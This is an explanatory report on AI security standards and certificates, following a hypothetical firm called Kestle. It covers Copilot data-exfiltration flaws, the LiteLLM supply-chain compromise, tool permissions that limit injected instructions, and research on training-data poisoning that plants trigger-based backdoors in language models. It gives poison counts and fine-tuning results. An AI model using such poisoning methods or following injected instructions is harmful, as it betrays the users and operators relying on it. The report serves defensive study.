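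Clause 10 requires looking for similar failures, which after EchoLeak would reasonably include checking whether other approved domains could forward data in the same way. Microsoft may have checked and missed Bing, or may have judged that other safeguards were enough. The auditors may have sampled other corrections, or may have seen a record of the check and accepted it. The published "zero non-conformities" fits any of these possibilities, so a buyer who wants to know should ask Microsoft what it changed after EchoLeak and how it searched for related flaws.

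### Flaws outside the scope

Several Microsoft products share the name Copilot. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* lists Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat as the services in scope, and Help Net Security reports that the 2026 audit added Copilot Studio. Neither source lists Copilot Personal, the consumer assistant. The United Nations University describes a 2026 flaw in Copilot Personal called CoSnitch, with a severity of 8.8, that also let an attacker extract data after a single click. Because Copilot Personal is not among the listed services, CoSnitch is not evidence against the certificate, nor does the certificate show that Copilot Personal is safe.

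Products inside and outside a certificate's scope can share the same flaw, however. Varonis first hid instructions in a link to attack Copilot Personal, and was surprised that the technique also worked on the enterprise search page. An organisation that investigates only its certified products could miss early warnings from flaws found in other products.

Customers' own controls fall outside the certificate's scope too. Microsoft's overview states that customers who seek certification must have an assessor evaluate their own controls and implementation. Collab365 makes the same point about the documents, permissions and agents in a customer's account. If Kestle bought Copilot and left its payroll folder open to all 300 employees, Copilot could reveal salaries to any of them, and Microsoft's certificate would still be accurate.

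### LiteLLM and the allegations against Delve

LiteLLM is software that lets a program use language models from many providers through one interface. According to later accounts, the company behind it held an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and a SOC 2 report. A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on an organisation's controls, and the Type 2 version covers how those controls operated over a period. Neither concerns ISO/IEC 42001.

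On 24 March 2026 someone uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public library of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they were available for about 40 minutes. They appear to have searched each machine for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials and sent them to a web domain that looked like LiteLLM's own. The company believes that the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner in its release process and the kind of tool auditors like to see, and then used stolen credentials to bypass that process and publish directly.

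TechCrunch's *Delve whistleblower strikes again, with alleged receipts about 'fake compliance'* reported that LiteLLM had obtained its attestations with the help of Delve, a startup that sells software for passing compliance audits. DeepDelver (2026), an anonymous author who claims to work for one of Delve's customers, had already accused the startup in *Delve* of supplying ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never happened. DeepDelver also alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions and steered customers to audit firms that signed them without checking.

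Much of the argument rests on a leaked spreadsheet that linked to hundreds of audit reports. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises an analysis that found nearly identical passages, with the same grammatical errors, in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports. All 259 Type 2 reports had word-for-word identical conclusions, down to a missing word. Auditors work from templates, so shared wording is normal. The repeated mistakes show that the reports had a common source, but not whether anyone tested the controls before signing. The stronger accusation, that the evidence was invented, depends more on accounts from DeepDelver and other customers.

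Delve denies the allegations, and its founder has publicly rejected them. The company says that it does not issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions, that customers can choose their auditors, and that the allegedly fabricated evidence consisted of standard templates.

Customers also bear some blame. DeepDelver writes that the author's company adopted Delve's standard policies knowing they were inaccurate, because nobody had time to rewrite them. An auditor who only compared the policies with the standard would have found them in order.

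Even if every allegation were true, that would not show that poor auditing caused the LiteLLM attack. The attackers apparently used credentials stolen through a tool that LiteLLM trusted, and an honest SOC 2 audit could easily have missed that weakness. There is also no sign that Delve was involved in the attack. If the allegations are true, LiteLLM's customers had much less evidence about its controls than they thought, regardless of the attack.

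LiteLLM's later actions suggest that it took the doubts seriously. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, Dholakia announced that the company would redo both attestations with Vanta, a Delve competitor, and was looking for independent auditors. The company has since published *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*.

IANS, which advises security teams, suggests two checks that would help any buyer or certified company. The first is to ask the company's compliance platform what the auditor sees and at what stage, and to confirm that the auditor designed the tests and received no pre-written conclusions. The second is to pick five to ten controls at random and see whether the evidence for them exists and is current. Kestle could do the second check in an afternoon.

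### Why a simple comparison misleads

Comparing breaches at certified and uncertified companies can't by itself show whether certification improves security. Suppose that, of 1,000 companies, half are careful and half careless. Careful companies have a 2% chance of a breach each year and careless ones 6%, and certification doesn't change either rate. Careful companies find certification easier, so 80% of them have a certificate, compared with 20% of careless ones. Certified companies notice 90% of their breaches because they keep better logs, while the others notice only half.

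| | Certified | Uncertified |
|---|---|---|
| Careful companies | 400 | 100 |
| Careless companies | 100 | 400 |
| Actual breaches in a year | 14 | 26 |
| Breaches that the company notices | about 13 | 13 |

In this example, certified companies have about half as many breaches even though the certificate has no effect, because the companies that choose certification already differ from those that don't. This selection effect can also make certified companies look less secure, since companies that handle valuable data face more demands for certificates and attract more attackers. The last row shows a separate problem. A researcher who can count only the breaches that companies notice and report would see no difference between the groups, although one has nearly twice as many breaches.

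### Studies of breaches

US law requires hospitals to report large breaches of patient data, which makes them useful for studying this question. *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) studied hospitals that attested to meeting the first stage of a federal programme for electronic health records, which required a security risk analysis among many other things. To reduce selection bias, the study matched these hospitals with similar ones that had not attested and compared how breaches changed in each group.

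Attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term but did not improve further the following year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose at first and fell later. The early rise may have occurred because hospitals began to notice accidents they had previously missed, or because new record systems gave staff new ways to make mistakes. This modestly supports the idea that attestation can change what an organisation does. It is weak evidence about ISO/IEC 42001, since the hospitals attested to something different and had a financial incentive from the government.

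*When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst et al., 2017) studied more than 5,000 US hospitals and 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. It used a statistical model to separate "substantive" adopters, which build new practices into daily work, from "symbolic" ones, which adopt them mainly for appearance. Buying more security technology did not directly reduce breaches, and it was less effective at symbolic adopters. The study inferred which hospitals were symbolic from features such as size, age and ownership rather than observing how staff worked, so the labels are open to dispute. But the finding matches a buyer's likely fear about certificates, that two organisations with the same controls on paper can get very different protection from them.

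Researchers studying ISO/IEC 27001 have often measured business performance instead of breaches. Podrecca, Culot, Nassimbeni and colleagues (2022), in *Information security and value creation*, followed certified companies listed in the United States and found gains in profitability and labour productivity. A certificate can win contracts without stopping any attacks, so these gains are weak evidence of better security. ISO/IEC 42001 is even harder to study because certified companies have had little time to accumulate incident records.

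### Certified products and sec-certs

Under Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, laboratories evaluate a particular product, such as a smart card or a firewall, against stated security requirements. Assurance levels run from 1 to 7, and higher levels require more documentation, testing and analysis. If any kind of certification is associated with fewer flaws, this one should be, because the evaluators examine the product itself.

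For *sec-certs*, Janovsky and colleagues (2024) wrote software that reads tens of thousands of certification documents and matches the certified products to known flaws in NIST's public database. They found that certain security requirements were associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. This is encouraging for the detailed requirements, but it is only a correlation. Manufacturers often seek high certification levels for smart cards, which run little code, while operating systems and network equipment contain far more code and attract more researchers. A product may therefore have few known vulnerabilities because it is secure, because it is simple, or because few people have looked for them.

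High assurance does not rule out a serious flaw either. In 2017 researchers discovered that Infineon chips generated weak encryption keys, which let an attacker work out a private key from the matching public one. The flaw, known as ROCA, affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards. The chips had Common Criteria certificates at level 5 with additions. Anyone who needed to know which other products contained the faulty component had to search through many unstructured certificates, one of the problems that sec-certs addresses.

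### What insurers and governments count

Insurance data come closer to showing which individual controls help. In *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments*, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan (2023) compared clients' answers to security questionnaires with their claims. Organisations that hardened their systems, by removing unneeded functions and applying secure settings, were almost six times less likely to have a cyber incident than those that did not. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, made a clear difference only when organisations used it for all critical data, remote logins and administrator accounts.

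The UK government runs Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme with five technical controls: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, access control and malware protection. It reports that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. Both sets of figures have the selection problem, because a company that hardens its systems is probably careful in other ways. Marsh McLennan also relied on what clients said about themselves. Still, a sixfold difference is large enough that it probably reflects some real effect. The result for multi-factor authentication is also hard to explain by carefulness alone, since companies with partial coverage had already made some effort.

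These schemes and questionnaires cover specific measures that someone can check on a machine. They were also built around ordinary attacks, such as stolen passwords and unpatched software, so they give no figure for how much any control reduces prompt injection.

### The case for a management system

Technical controls become less effective unless someone maintains them. In the Marsh McLennan data, multi-factor authentication helps only if it covers every important account. Because new accounts appear each week, someone has to own the list, find the exceptions and have the authority to close them. Under a management system, the organisation assigns that job and checks that it is done. This is the strongest reason to think that management and security are connected, and the hospital study by Angst and colleagues points in the same direction.

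The LiteLLM attack shows why this matters. LiteLLM warned that the malicious package could arrive as a hidden dependency, installed automatically because another tool needed it. An engineer at Kestle would have to search every server and build record to find out whether the company was exposed. An up-to-date inventory might cut that search to ten minutes. Kestle would then need to know who could replace the stolen keys, which services would stop when they did, and whom to tell. LiteLLM advised replacing every credential on an affected machine, which is hard for a company that has no list of them.

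LiteLLM's response is a reasonable example of correction. It removed the packages, changed its maintainers' credentials, brought in outside investigators and paused releases. It then compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with its source code and, on 30 March, published a clean version through a rebuilt release process with better separation between its parts. This work did not depend on a certificate, and the company did it while the value of its existing attestations was in doubt. Under a management standard, organisations are supposed to prepare for such work in advance.

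Microsoft's handling of EchoLeak supports the same argument, with a qualification. The company had a way to receive the report, staff to repair the flaw, and servers where it could apply the fix for every customer at once. The repair still took about four months and two attempts, and a similar escape route turned up a year later. A management system can make someone responsible for looking for related flaws, but how thorough the search is depends on the skill of the people doing it and the time they get.

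## How do control catalogues fit under a management system?

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to identify its risks and choose controls for them, but leaves it to work out most of the technical controls itself. In a control catalogue, security specialists have already listed the measures that systems like Kestle's usually need, so Kestle can pick from their list.

Some catalogues are closer to technical implementation than others. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit that writes guidance on cloud security, publishes the AICM, which lists control objectives. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), an open community of security practitioners, publishes the AISVS, which lists requirements that a tester can check. Neither catalogue specifies individual settings, which depend on the products an organisation uses.

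### One permission, from clause to setting

Suppose Kestle's risk assessment contains the line "a customer's email could make the assistant issue a refund", and Kestle wants to limit the tools its assistant can use. Kestle needs a control for this risk under clause 6.1.3, but Annex A offers little help. The nearest control, A.9.4, requires the organisation to ensure that people use an AI system according to its intended uses and documentation. Open Security Architecture's *ISO 42001:2023 Control Mappings* pairs A.9.4 with "least functionality", a control in NIST SP 800-53 that limits a system to the functions it needs. The pairing is reasonable, but an auditor could accept a usage policy as evidence for A.9.4 and never look at the assistant's tools.

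The AICM is more specific. Its objective IAM-18 applies least privilege to agents by limiting them to the tools and plugins needed for the current task.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) gives auditors six steps for checking IAM-18, covering written policies, the staff who can configure agents, separation of duties, credential handling, activity logs and emergency overrides. In none of these steps does the auditor compare an agent's tools with its task, which is the point of the objective, so an auditor who followed only these steps could pass an assistant with a refund tool it never needs. The steps for a related objective, AIS-11 on security boundaries for agents, come closer to this comparison because the auditor requests a list of agent roles and the actions each may take, and verifies that a technical barrier enforces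 the list. Kestle should use the two objectives together.

AISVS turns the objective into testable requirements. In *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, the assurance firm LRQA's summary for security managers, Beard mentions requirements for human approval of high-impact actions, permission checks for each tool, and validation of the access token on every request. The tool and token checks are in AISVS's chapter on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI applications to tools. Kestle could test them by calling the refund tool with a token that covers only order look-ups and checking whether the tool rejects the call.

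The last step is a setting. Suppose Kestle runs the assistant on Amazon Web Services (AWS), with each tool as a separate function. An administrator can attach a policy to the assistant's account role that lists the functions it may start, and AWS refuses any action that no policy allows. If the role for answering questions can start the order look-up but not the refund function, the assistant cannot start a refund during that task, even if it tries to follow an instruction injected into a complaint. AWS advises its customers to "assume an agent can do anything within its granted entitlements" and to design controls accordingly.

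| Layer | What Kestle writes or sets | What someone can check |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, clause 6.1.3 | Treat the risk that an email triggers a refund | Management has approved a treatment plan |
| AICM, IAM-18 and AIS-11 | The assistant has only the tools its task needs | Each tool on the list has a reason |
| AISVS, agent and MCP chapters | The refund tool rejects a token without refund permission | A test call fails |
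| AWS policy | The question-answering role can start only the look-up function | The live policy matches the list |

The setting has limits. When an employee actually wants to issue a refund, the assistant needs the refund function, so protection depends on checks inside the tool, such as matching the payment to an existing order. Permissions can also be too broad. *How to Fix Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks*, from Auth0, which sells access-management software, gives the example of an email summariser that can also delete and send mail. It recommends permissions for individual actions instead of access to a whole service.

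An auditor can read the table downwards to see how Kestle treats a risk. If an engineer wants to add a function to the AWS policy, reading upwards shows why it was missing. The live policy and the failed test call are also useful audit evidence, since the evidence for a control in the Statement of Applicability has to go beyond the policy document, according to *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls* (Few-Wiegratz, 2026). Kestle does not need a new management system to do this. Speakeasy, which sells software for controlling agents, argues that clause 6.1.3 of ISO/IEC 27001 already covers agents, and that the only change is that controls are now enforced at the tool call.

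### AISVS

OWASP modelled AISVS on its older standard for web applications. Version 1.0, released in 2026, contains 191 requirements in 12 chapters. The chapters cover training data, input validation, changes to models, infrastructure, access control, the model supply chain, model behaviour and output, memory and vector databases, agents, MCP, resistance to adversarial attack, and monitoring. Each requirement belongs to one of three levels, which reflect how much protection a system needs.

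Requirement C9.4.3 is typical: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." Kestle could check it by comparing the schedule with the dates it last replaced the keys its assistant uses to identify itself. But Kestle chooses the schedule, and replacing the keys every five years would satisfy the wording. Even a testable requirement can therefore leave the most important number to the organisation.

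OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* deliberately leaves out governance. Its introduction refers readers instead to ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and guides to the EU AI Act. The introduction also states that AISVS does not define a method for assessing risk, so a company that used it alone would have 191 things to verify and no procedure for deciding which of them matter.

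OWASP also maintains a 60-page research wiki that covers every requirement. It describes the attacks each requirement defends against, how to verify it, what evidence to collect, the open questions and how mature the available tools are. The wiki may help a small team more than the requirements themselves, because the team can check whether mature tools exist before spending a week looking for one.

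### The AICM and its mapping to ISO/IEC 42001

The Cloud Security Alliance released the first version of its AI Controls Matrix (AICM) in July 2025, with 243 control objectives in 18 domains (*AI Controls Matrix v1*, 2025). Version 1.1 has 247 control objectives and comes with a questionnaire of 320 questions, according to Bregkou's *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026). Colby's *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001* (2026), an auditor's comparison published a month later, gives the same totals. Articles from before the summer of 2026 give the earlier total of 243.

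The AICM contains all of the Cloud Controls Matrix, CSA's catalogue for cloud services, so it includes general security controls such as a clean-desk rule. The main addition is a domain on model security, with 13 controls on subjects such as poisoning and the protection of model weights. Unlike AISVS, the AICM also covers governance. Many of its entries require the organisation to establish, approve and communicate a policy, and one requires a corrective action plan for audit findings, much as clause 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 does. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 will therefore already have done part of the work the AICM requires.

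CSA publishes separate guidance for five roles: cloud provider, model provider, provider of a platform that connects models, application provider, and AI customer. Kestle has two of these roles because it builds its own assistant and rents the model inside it. The separate guidance helps Kestle see which controls it must put in place itself and which it must ask its provider about.

For the mapping to ISO/IEC 42001, CSA judged whether the standard covers each of the 247 objectives:

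- 145 objectives (59%) have no gap
- 97 (39%) have a partial gap
- 5 (2%) have a full gap.

These figures describe how far the text of the standard covers each objective. They do not show that a certified company meets 59% of the AICM. A general requirement to treat risks can match a very specific objective on paper.

CSA also seems to have judged ISO/IEC 42001 generously. Bregkou reports 110 full gaps for NIST's AI risk guidance, and explains that the guidance leaves subjects such as data-centre security, key management and business continuity to other documents. ISO/IEC 42001 also has no control devoted to any of these subjects, yet it has only five full gaps. Neighbouring standards may account for some of the difference. Reavis (2025) reports in *Announcing the AI Controls Matrix and ISO/IEC 42001 Mapping* that the first version of the mapping cited ISO/IEC 27001 and its companion ISO/IEC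 27002 where their controls might close a partial gap. Kestle should therefore read the rows that concern its own risks and ignore the percentages.

### NIST's overlays

US federal agencies have used the general controls in NIST SP 800-53 for years. An overlay adapts that catalogue to one kind of system. Its writers select the controls that apply, modify or supplement them, and set values that the catalogue leaves open, such as how many failed logins should lock an account.

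In 2025 NIST began a series called "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems". On 20 October 2026 it changed "Securing AI Systems" to "Super Intelligence Systems", following an executive order of 29 September that tells federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The new name does not mean that the project now concerns machines more intelligent than people. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, written before the change, gives résumé screening and credit decisions as examples of predictive AI, one of the five planned subjects. The others are generative assistants, single agents, groups of agents working together, and controls for AI developers.

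NIST's page for *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists only two drafts, a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI, released in January 2026 for discussion at a workshop. Both still carry the old name. The page lists no full public draft of any overlay, and nothing beyond the concept paper for assistants or agents, the two subjects Kestle needs. Until those overlays appear, Kestle can adapt the SP 800-53 controls itself.

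NIST expects the overlays to suit organisations that already use SP 800-53, since those organisations have processes for planning controls and assessing whether they work. Like AISVS, the overlays rely on the organisation already running something like a management system.

### Does STAR for AI Level 2 add testing?

CSA runs the STAR Registry, where companies publish information about their security. At Level 1 of its AI programme, a company answers the AICM questionnaire about its own service and can have software called Valid-AI-ted score the answers.

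Level 2 opened on 20 November 2025. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) set three conditions: an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited body, a completed questionnaire, and an automated score for the answers. A company could answer "yes" for a control with minor gaps if it documented the gaps and included a plan and a date for fixing them. Reavis had called this version "provisional".

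In that form, Level 2 added disclosure but no testing. Auditors had examined the management system, the company had described its controls, and software had graded the description. Software can catch a vague answer, but it can't detect that a clear and confident one is false. Disclosure is still useful to a buyer like Kestle, which could compare two suppliers question by question before signing a contract. A supplier that had put a false answer on a public registry would also have trouble explaining it.

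The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) has since widened the rules for Level 2, which it calls an "independent assessment path". Its *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes several routes, including one that extends an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and does not require ISO/IEC 42001. On the ISO/IEC 42001 route, the certificate shows that the management system exists, and the AICM part shows that the company has put further controls in place and had them assessed. Colby wrote in August 2026 that Level 2 is available only to companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but that was the original rule, and CSA's own page is the better guide to the current one.

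The new rules should bring more outside checking, but an assessor can examine controls without attacking them. CSA's auditing guidelines mostly call for inspection. For input validation, for example, the auditor confirms that the company runs red-team exercises (simulated attacks) and acts on the findings. For tool isolation, the auditor reviews reports of penetration tests done by others. A buyer should ask a Level 2 supplier which route it took and under which version of the rules, and request a summary of the tests the assessor reviewed.

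CSA is also preparing an annex that builds on the AICM and covers catastrophic AI risk. According to Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026), CSA planned to develop validation protocols in the last three months of 2026, run pilot assessments in the first half of 2027 and publish registry entries after that.

### Other documents a buyer may meet

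Suppliers and consultants mention many other documents, and a reader cannot tell from a document's name whether it is guidance, a standard or a certificate that someone sells.

| Document | What it is | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance on security threats to AI systems | Draft international standard in 2025; ISO's catalogue shows the current stage |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | European baseline security requirements for AI models and systems | Published around the start of 2026 |
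| OWASP AI Exchange | Open online collection of AI threats and controls | Available; its links to other standards were in beta in April 2026 |
| OWASP's Agent Control Standard | Guidance on enforcing limits while an agent runs | Donated to OWASP; announced September 2026 |
| AIUC-1 | Certification of AI agents for security, safety and reliability | In use; the AICM maps to the edition for the second quarter of 2026 |
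| HITRUST's AI assessment | Certification that adds AI security controls to a general HITRUST assessment | Offered since late 2024 |

AIUC-1 is the closest of these to what a buyer of an agent wants, but it covers less than the buyer might assume. Bregkou found that 104 of the 247 AICM objectives have no counterpart in it. Of those, 97 concern general matters such as physical security and staff devices, which AIUC-1 deliberately leaves to ISO/IEC 27001, the privacy standard ISO/IEC 27701 and SOC 2. A buyer who receives an AIUC-1 certificate should ask for one of those as well.

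### Ageing, overlap and cost

Critics object that catalogues age. The AICM was less than a year old when version 1.1 changed some of its numbering. AIS-08 is input validation in Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3*, but in version 1.1 it is API security, and input validation is now AIS-09. If Kestle's Statement of Applicability cites "AIS-08" without a version, it now points to the wrong control. OWASP warns of the same problem and recommends including the version in each identifier, as in v1.0-C9.4.3.

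Changes in the attacks matter more than changes in a catalogue's numbering. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) used data from thousands of real incidents to revise its list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. Excessive agency, which means giving an AI system more power than it needs, is now third, and a catalogue written mainly for chatbots would do little to address it. More precise requirements also tend to go out of date faster. The AISVS chapter on MCP will lose much of its value if developers move to another protocol, whereas the AICM's objective of giving agents only necessary tools should outlast several protocols. This is a reason to keep the objective and the requirement side by side, as in the table for Kestle's refund tool, and to replace the requirement when the technology changes.

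Catalogues also overlap. The *Agent Authority Least Privilege Framework* from FINOS, an open-source group for the financial industry, restricts agents to the tools and data they strictly need, almost exactly as IAM-18 does. Agreement between catalogues is mildly reassuring, though it may not be independent, since their writers read one another's work. The overlap also makes extra work for companies that have to prove the same control several times in different words.

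The main attempt to reduce this fragmentation is MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination), which began at a meeting in Arlington, Virginia, on 21 April 2026. According to the SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026), the founding participants are OWASP, NIST, CSA, SANS (a security training organisation), the Center for Internet Security, the Coalition for Secure AI and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. They intend to share their plans, agree on definitions of terms such as "safety", "security" and "risk", and coordinate through a common online repository, rather than write another framework. The OWASP AI Exchange contributed a taxonomy that links terms and controls across the participants' documents.

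SANS supports the case for MOSAIC with a survey in which 27% of organisations reported breaches linked to gaps in their teams' skills, but this does not show that conflicting guidance causes breaches. MOSAIC may still save people time, especially if the shared taxonomy is accurate. NIST's crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001 contains errors, so tables linking one document to another need checking. ISO and ETSI are not among the founding participants, so companies that need their standards will have to make some of the connections themselves.

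The objection about cost is harder to answer. AISVS and the AICM together contain 438 entries. If Kestle spent half a day on each, that would take one person 219 days, or about a year. But Kestle can set aside most of the chapter on training data because it trains no model, and leave the protection of model weights to its provider. It can begin with the entries on agents and access, since it could lose money through the refund tool. However, someone has to know which entries to leave out, and a company of 300 people may have nobody who does. A large customer may also send Kestle the full questionnaire, whatever Kestle thinks is relevant.

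### What a catalogue cannot do alone

Suppose Kestle had no management system, and one conscientious engineer worked through AISVS in March. Every test passed, and the question-answering role could start only the order look-up. In June the customer service manager asked for the assistant to issue discount codes as well, and a different engineer added the new function to the AWS policy that afternoon. The list of tools would now be wrong, and the March results would still be filed as passed although nobody had repeated the tests.

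Nothing in OWASP's AISVS would have stopped this, because a requirement about tool permissions cannot make Kestle's staff reconsider those permissions when the assistant changes. Under clause 8 of ISO/IEC 42001, a proposal to add a significant new tool should lead to a new risk assessment, and someone in a named role should be responsible for it.

Managers also have to decide which risks to accept, because a catalogue such as AISVS does not account for a company's profits or tolerance for fraud. If a discount code costs Kestle at most £5, its managers might reasonably decide that the tool needs no human approval, even though a stricter company would insist on it. They are accountable for that decision, and it is easier to revisit if they write down their reasons.

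Finally, a failed test shows an engineer that a control is broken, but it is clause 10 that obliges Kestle to repair it.

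## Which controls protect the data, the model and the supply chain?

An attacker can compromise an AI system before it answers its first question by corrupting its training data, planting a harmful model or software package, altering the model before it is deployed, or stealing the weights. Kestle rents its model, so its provider has to deal with most of these attacks. But suppose Kestle also wants its own small model to sort complaints by urgency, and an engineer proposes downloading a free model and fine-tuning it (training it further) on 20,000 old customer emails. Kestle would then need many controls that it can otherwise leave to its provider.

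Most of the AISVS requirements below come from an April 2026 text of the chapter *C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control*, so their wording and numbers may differ in the released version 1.0.

### Poisoned training data

Attackers often poison data to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. The model behaves normally otherwise, so ordinary tests often miss the backdoor. Language models are exposed to this attack because much of their training text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish a page. Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

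Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numerical weights that training adjusts), and generally gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens (words or word fragments). The attack succeeded if the trigger made the trained model produce gibberish.

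The attack needed more than 100 planted documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. An attacker who needed to supply 0.1% of that text would have had to plant about 600 times as much.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests followed by a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

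The pretraining result is limited to backdoors that Anthropic describes in its own summary as simple and low-stakes, such as making a model produce gibberish. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a related backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The researchers did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

A follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), examined that later training. It used clean training to turn poisoned models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters into agents. The backdoor survived with one design of poisoned text but was much weaker from the start with another. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the attacker's output in at most 0.06% of samples. The poison made up 0.1% of the training data, so the follow-up does not show that 250 documents could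 leave a lasting backdoor in a large assistant.

For Kestle's project, fine-tuning is the closer comparison. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used 24,500 training examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of those 4,500 (2%) made the attack succeed more than 90% of the time when the trigger was present and almost never without it. Sorting complaints is a different task, so the figure may not apply, but one dissatisfied customer could easily send 90 emails.

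### Controls on training data

Kestle should start by recording where each email came from, including the sender, date and mailbox. If it later discovers a poisoner, it can remove everything that person sent and retrain the model. HITRUST's AI assessment requires organisations to keep an inventory of the data they use for training, fine-tuning and document search, including each source's origin and sensitivity. They must review the inventory at least twice a year. The security firm Trail of Bits says in *Datasig* (2025) that after an attack most organisations cannot say what data they used to train a model.

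Integrity checks protect the data after Kestle has collected it. A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. Kestle computes a hash when it approves the emails and again just before training, and stops if the two differ. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* recommends storing a dataset's hash to show that no poisoner has modified it. But the check can't reveal poison that was in the data before the first hash. Souly's attackers put their text on the web before the developer collects it, so the hashes would match even with that text in the dataset.

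Few people should be able to change the data or the labels. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of a program that identifies vehicles by sound, describes an attacker who can write to any unsigned stage of the training process, such as the file of labels. The attacker wants the program to mistake trucks for cars while its overall accuracy stays high enough to avoid suspicion. A temporary worker who labels Kestle's complaints could similarly mislabel the complaints about one product.

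The AISVS chapter on training data requires access controls and audit logs on labelling platforms, and hashes or digital signatures on labels. A tester could change one label from "urgent" to "routine" and check whether the hash still matches. The chapter does not require anyone to compare the hashes, so Kestle should add a requirement that the training program compare them and not start if there is a mismatch.

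Of these controls, only screening is meant to detect the poison. Kestle can remove duplicates and random strings, and have a person read a sample. These steps would probably catch the gibberish documents in the Souly experiment, but not a polite complaint with an ordinary phrase as its trigger. Limiting how many emails Kestle uses from each sender may help more, because the number of poisoned examples matters so much. If the limit were five per customer, an attacker who needed 90 poisoned emails would have to pose as 18 customers.

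### Models from outside

Kestle's engineer now has to choose a model to download. The file could contain code that attacks the engineer's computer, someone could have replaced it after publication, or its publisher could have deliberately hidden a backdoor in it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) warns that attackers can fine-tune an existing model on poisoned data, which gives them a useful model to offer.

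Choosing a safe file format largely removes the risk of hidden code. Files in pickle, an older format from the Python programming language, "can execute arbitrary code when loaded", according to SC Media, so an engineer who just tries out a model could lose control of the machine. The safetensors format stores only numbers and a short description of them. Kestle can enforce a simple rule that its software loads only safetensors files.

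Scanners search model files for suspicious code, but attackers can disguise it. TianPan.co's *Sign Your Weights* (2026), a personal blog post, calls scanning for a list of forbidden code "a treadmill, not a defense". It also points out that safetensors doesn't prevent weights from being replaced, so an attacker who can write to Kestle's storage can still swap in weights that behave differently.

Signatures address that replacement. OpenSSF, a foundation for the security of open-source software, published a standard way to sign models in 2025, and NVIDIA uses it to sign each version of the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue. The method works as follows:

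1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model, including the settings.
2. The software writes the file names and hashes into one list, the manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes.
3. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key that nobody else should have.
4. Kestle checks the signature with the matching public key, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest.

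If an attacker changes a single weight, the hashes no longer match. If the attacker also rewrites the manifest, the signature fails.

### Why a valid signature does not prove good behaviour

Kestle's signature check compares files and keys without running the model. Suppose 250 poisoned pages in the publisher's training data gave the model a backdoor. If the publisher signs the model without knowing this, Kestle's check still passes, because Kestle received exactly the file the publisher released.

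A valid signature also shows only which key signed the file. Anyone who steals the key can sign anything, much as LiteLLM's attackers apparently used stolen credentials to publish their packages. The OpenSSF standard accepts self-signed certificates, according to the security firm HiddenLayer, which helped develop it. Anyone can create such a certificate in any name, so Kestle needs a trustworthy source to tell it which key belongs to the publisher.

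A publisher can sign both a model and statements about it, such as which dataset it came from or which scan it passed. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) argue that publishers rarely tie such claims cryptographically to the files they describe. They propose a gate that checks this evidence before a model enters training, fine-tuning or deployment. The gate would stop someone from attaching a clean scan report to a different model. A publisher could still sign a false report, but the signature would show who made it.

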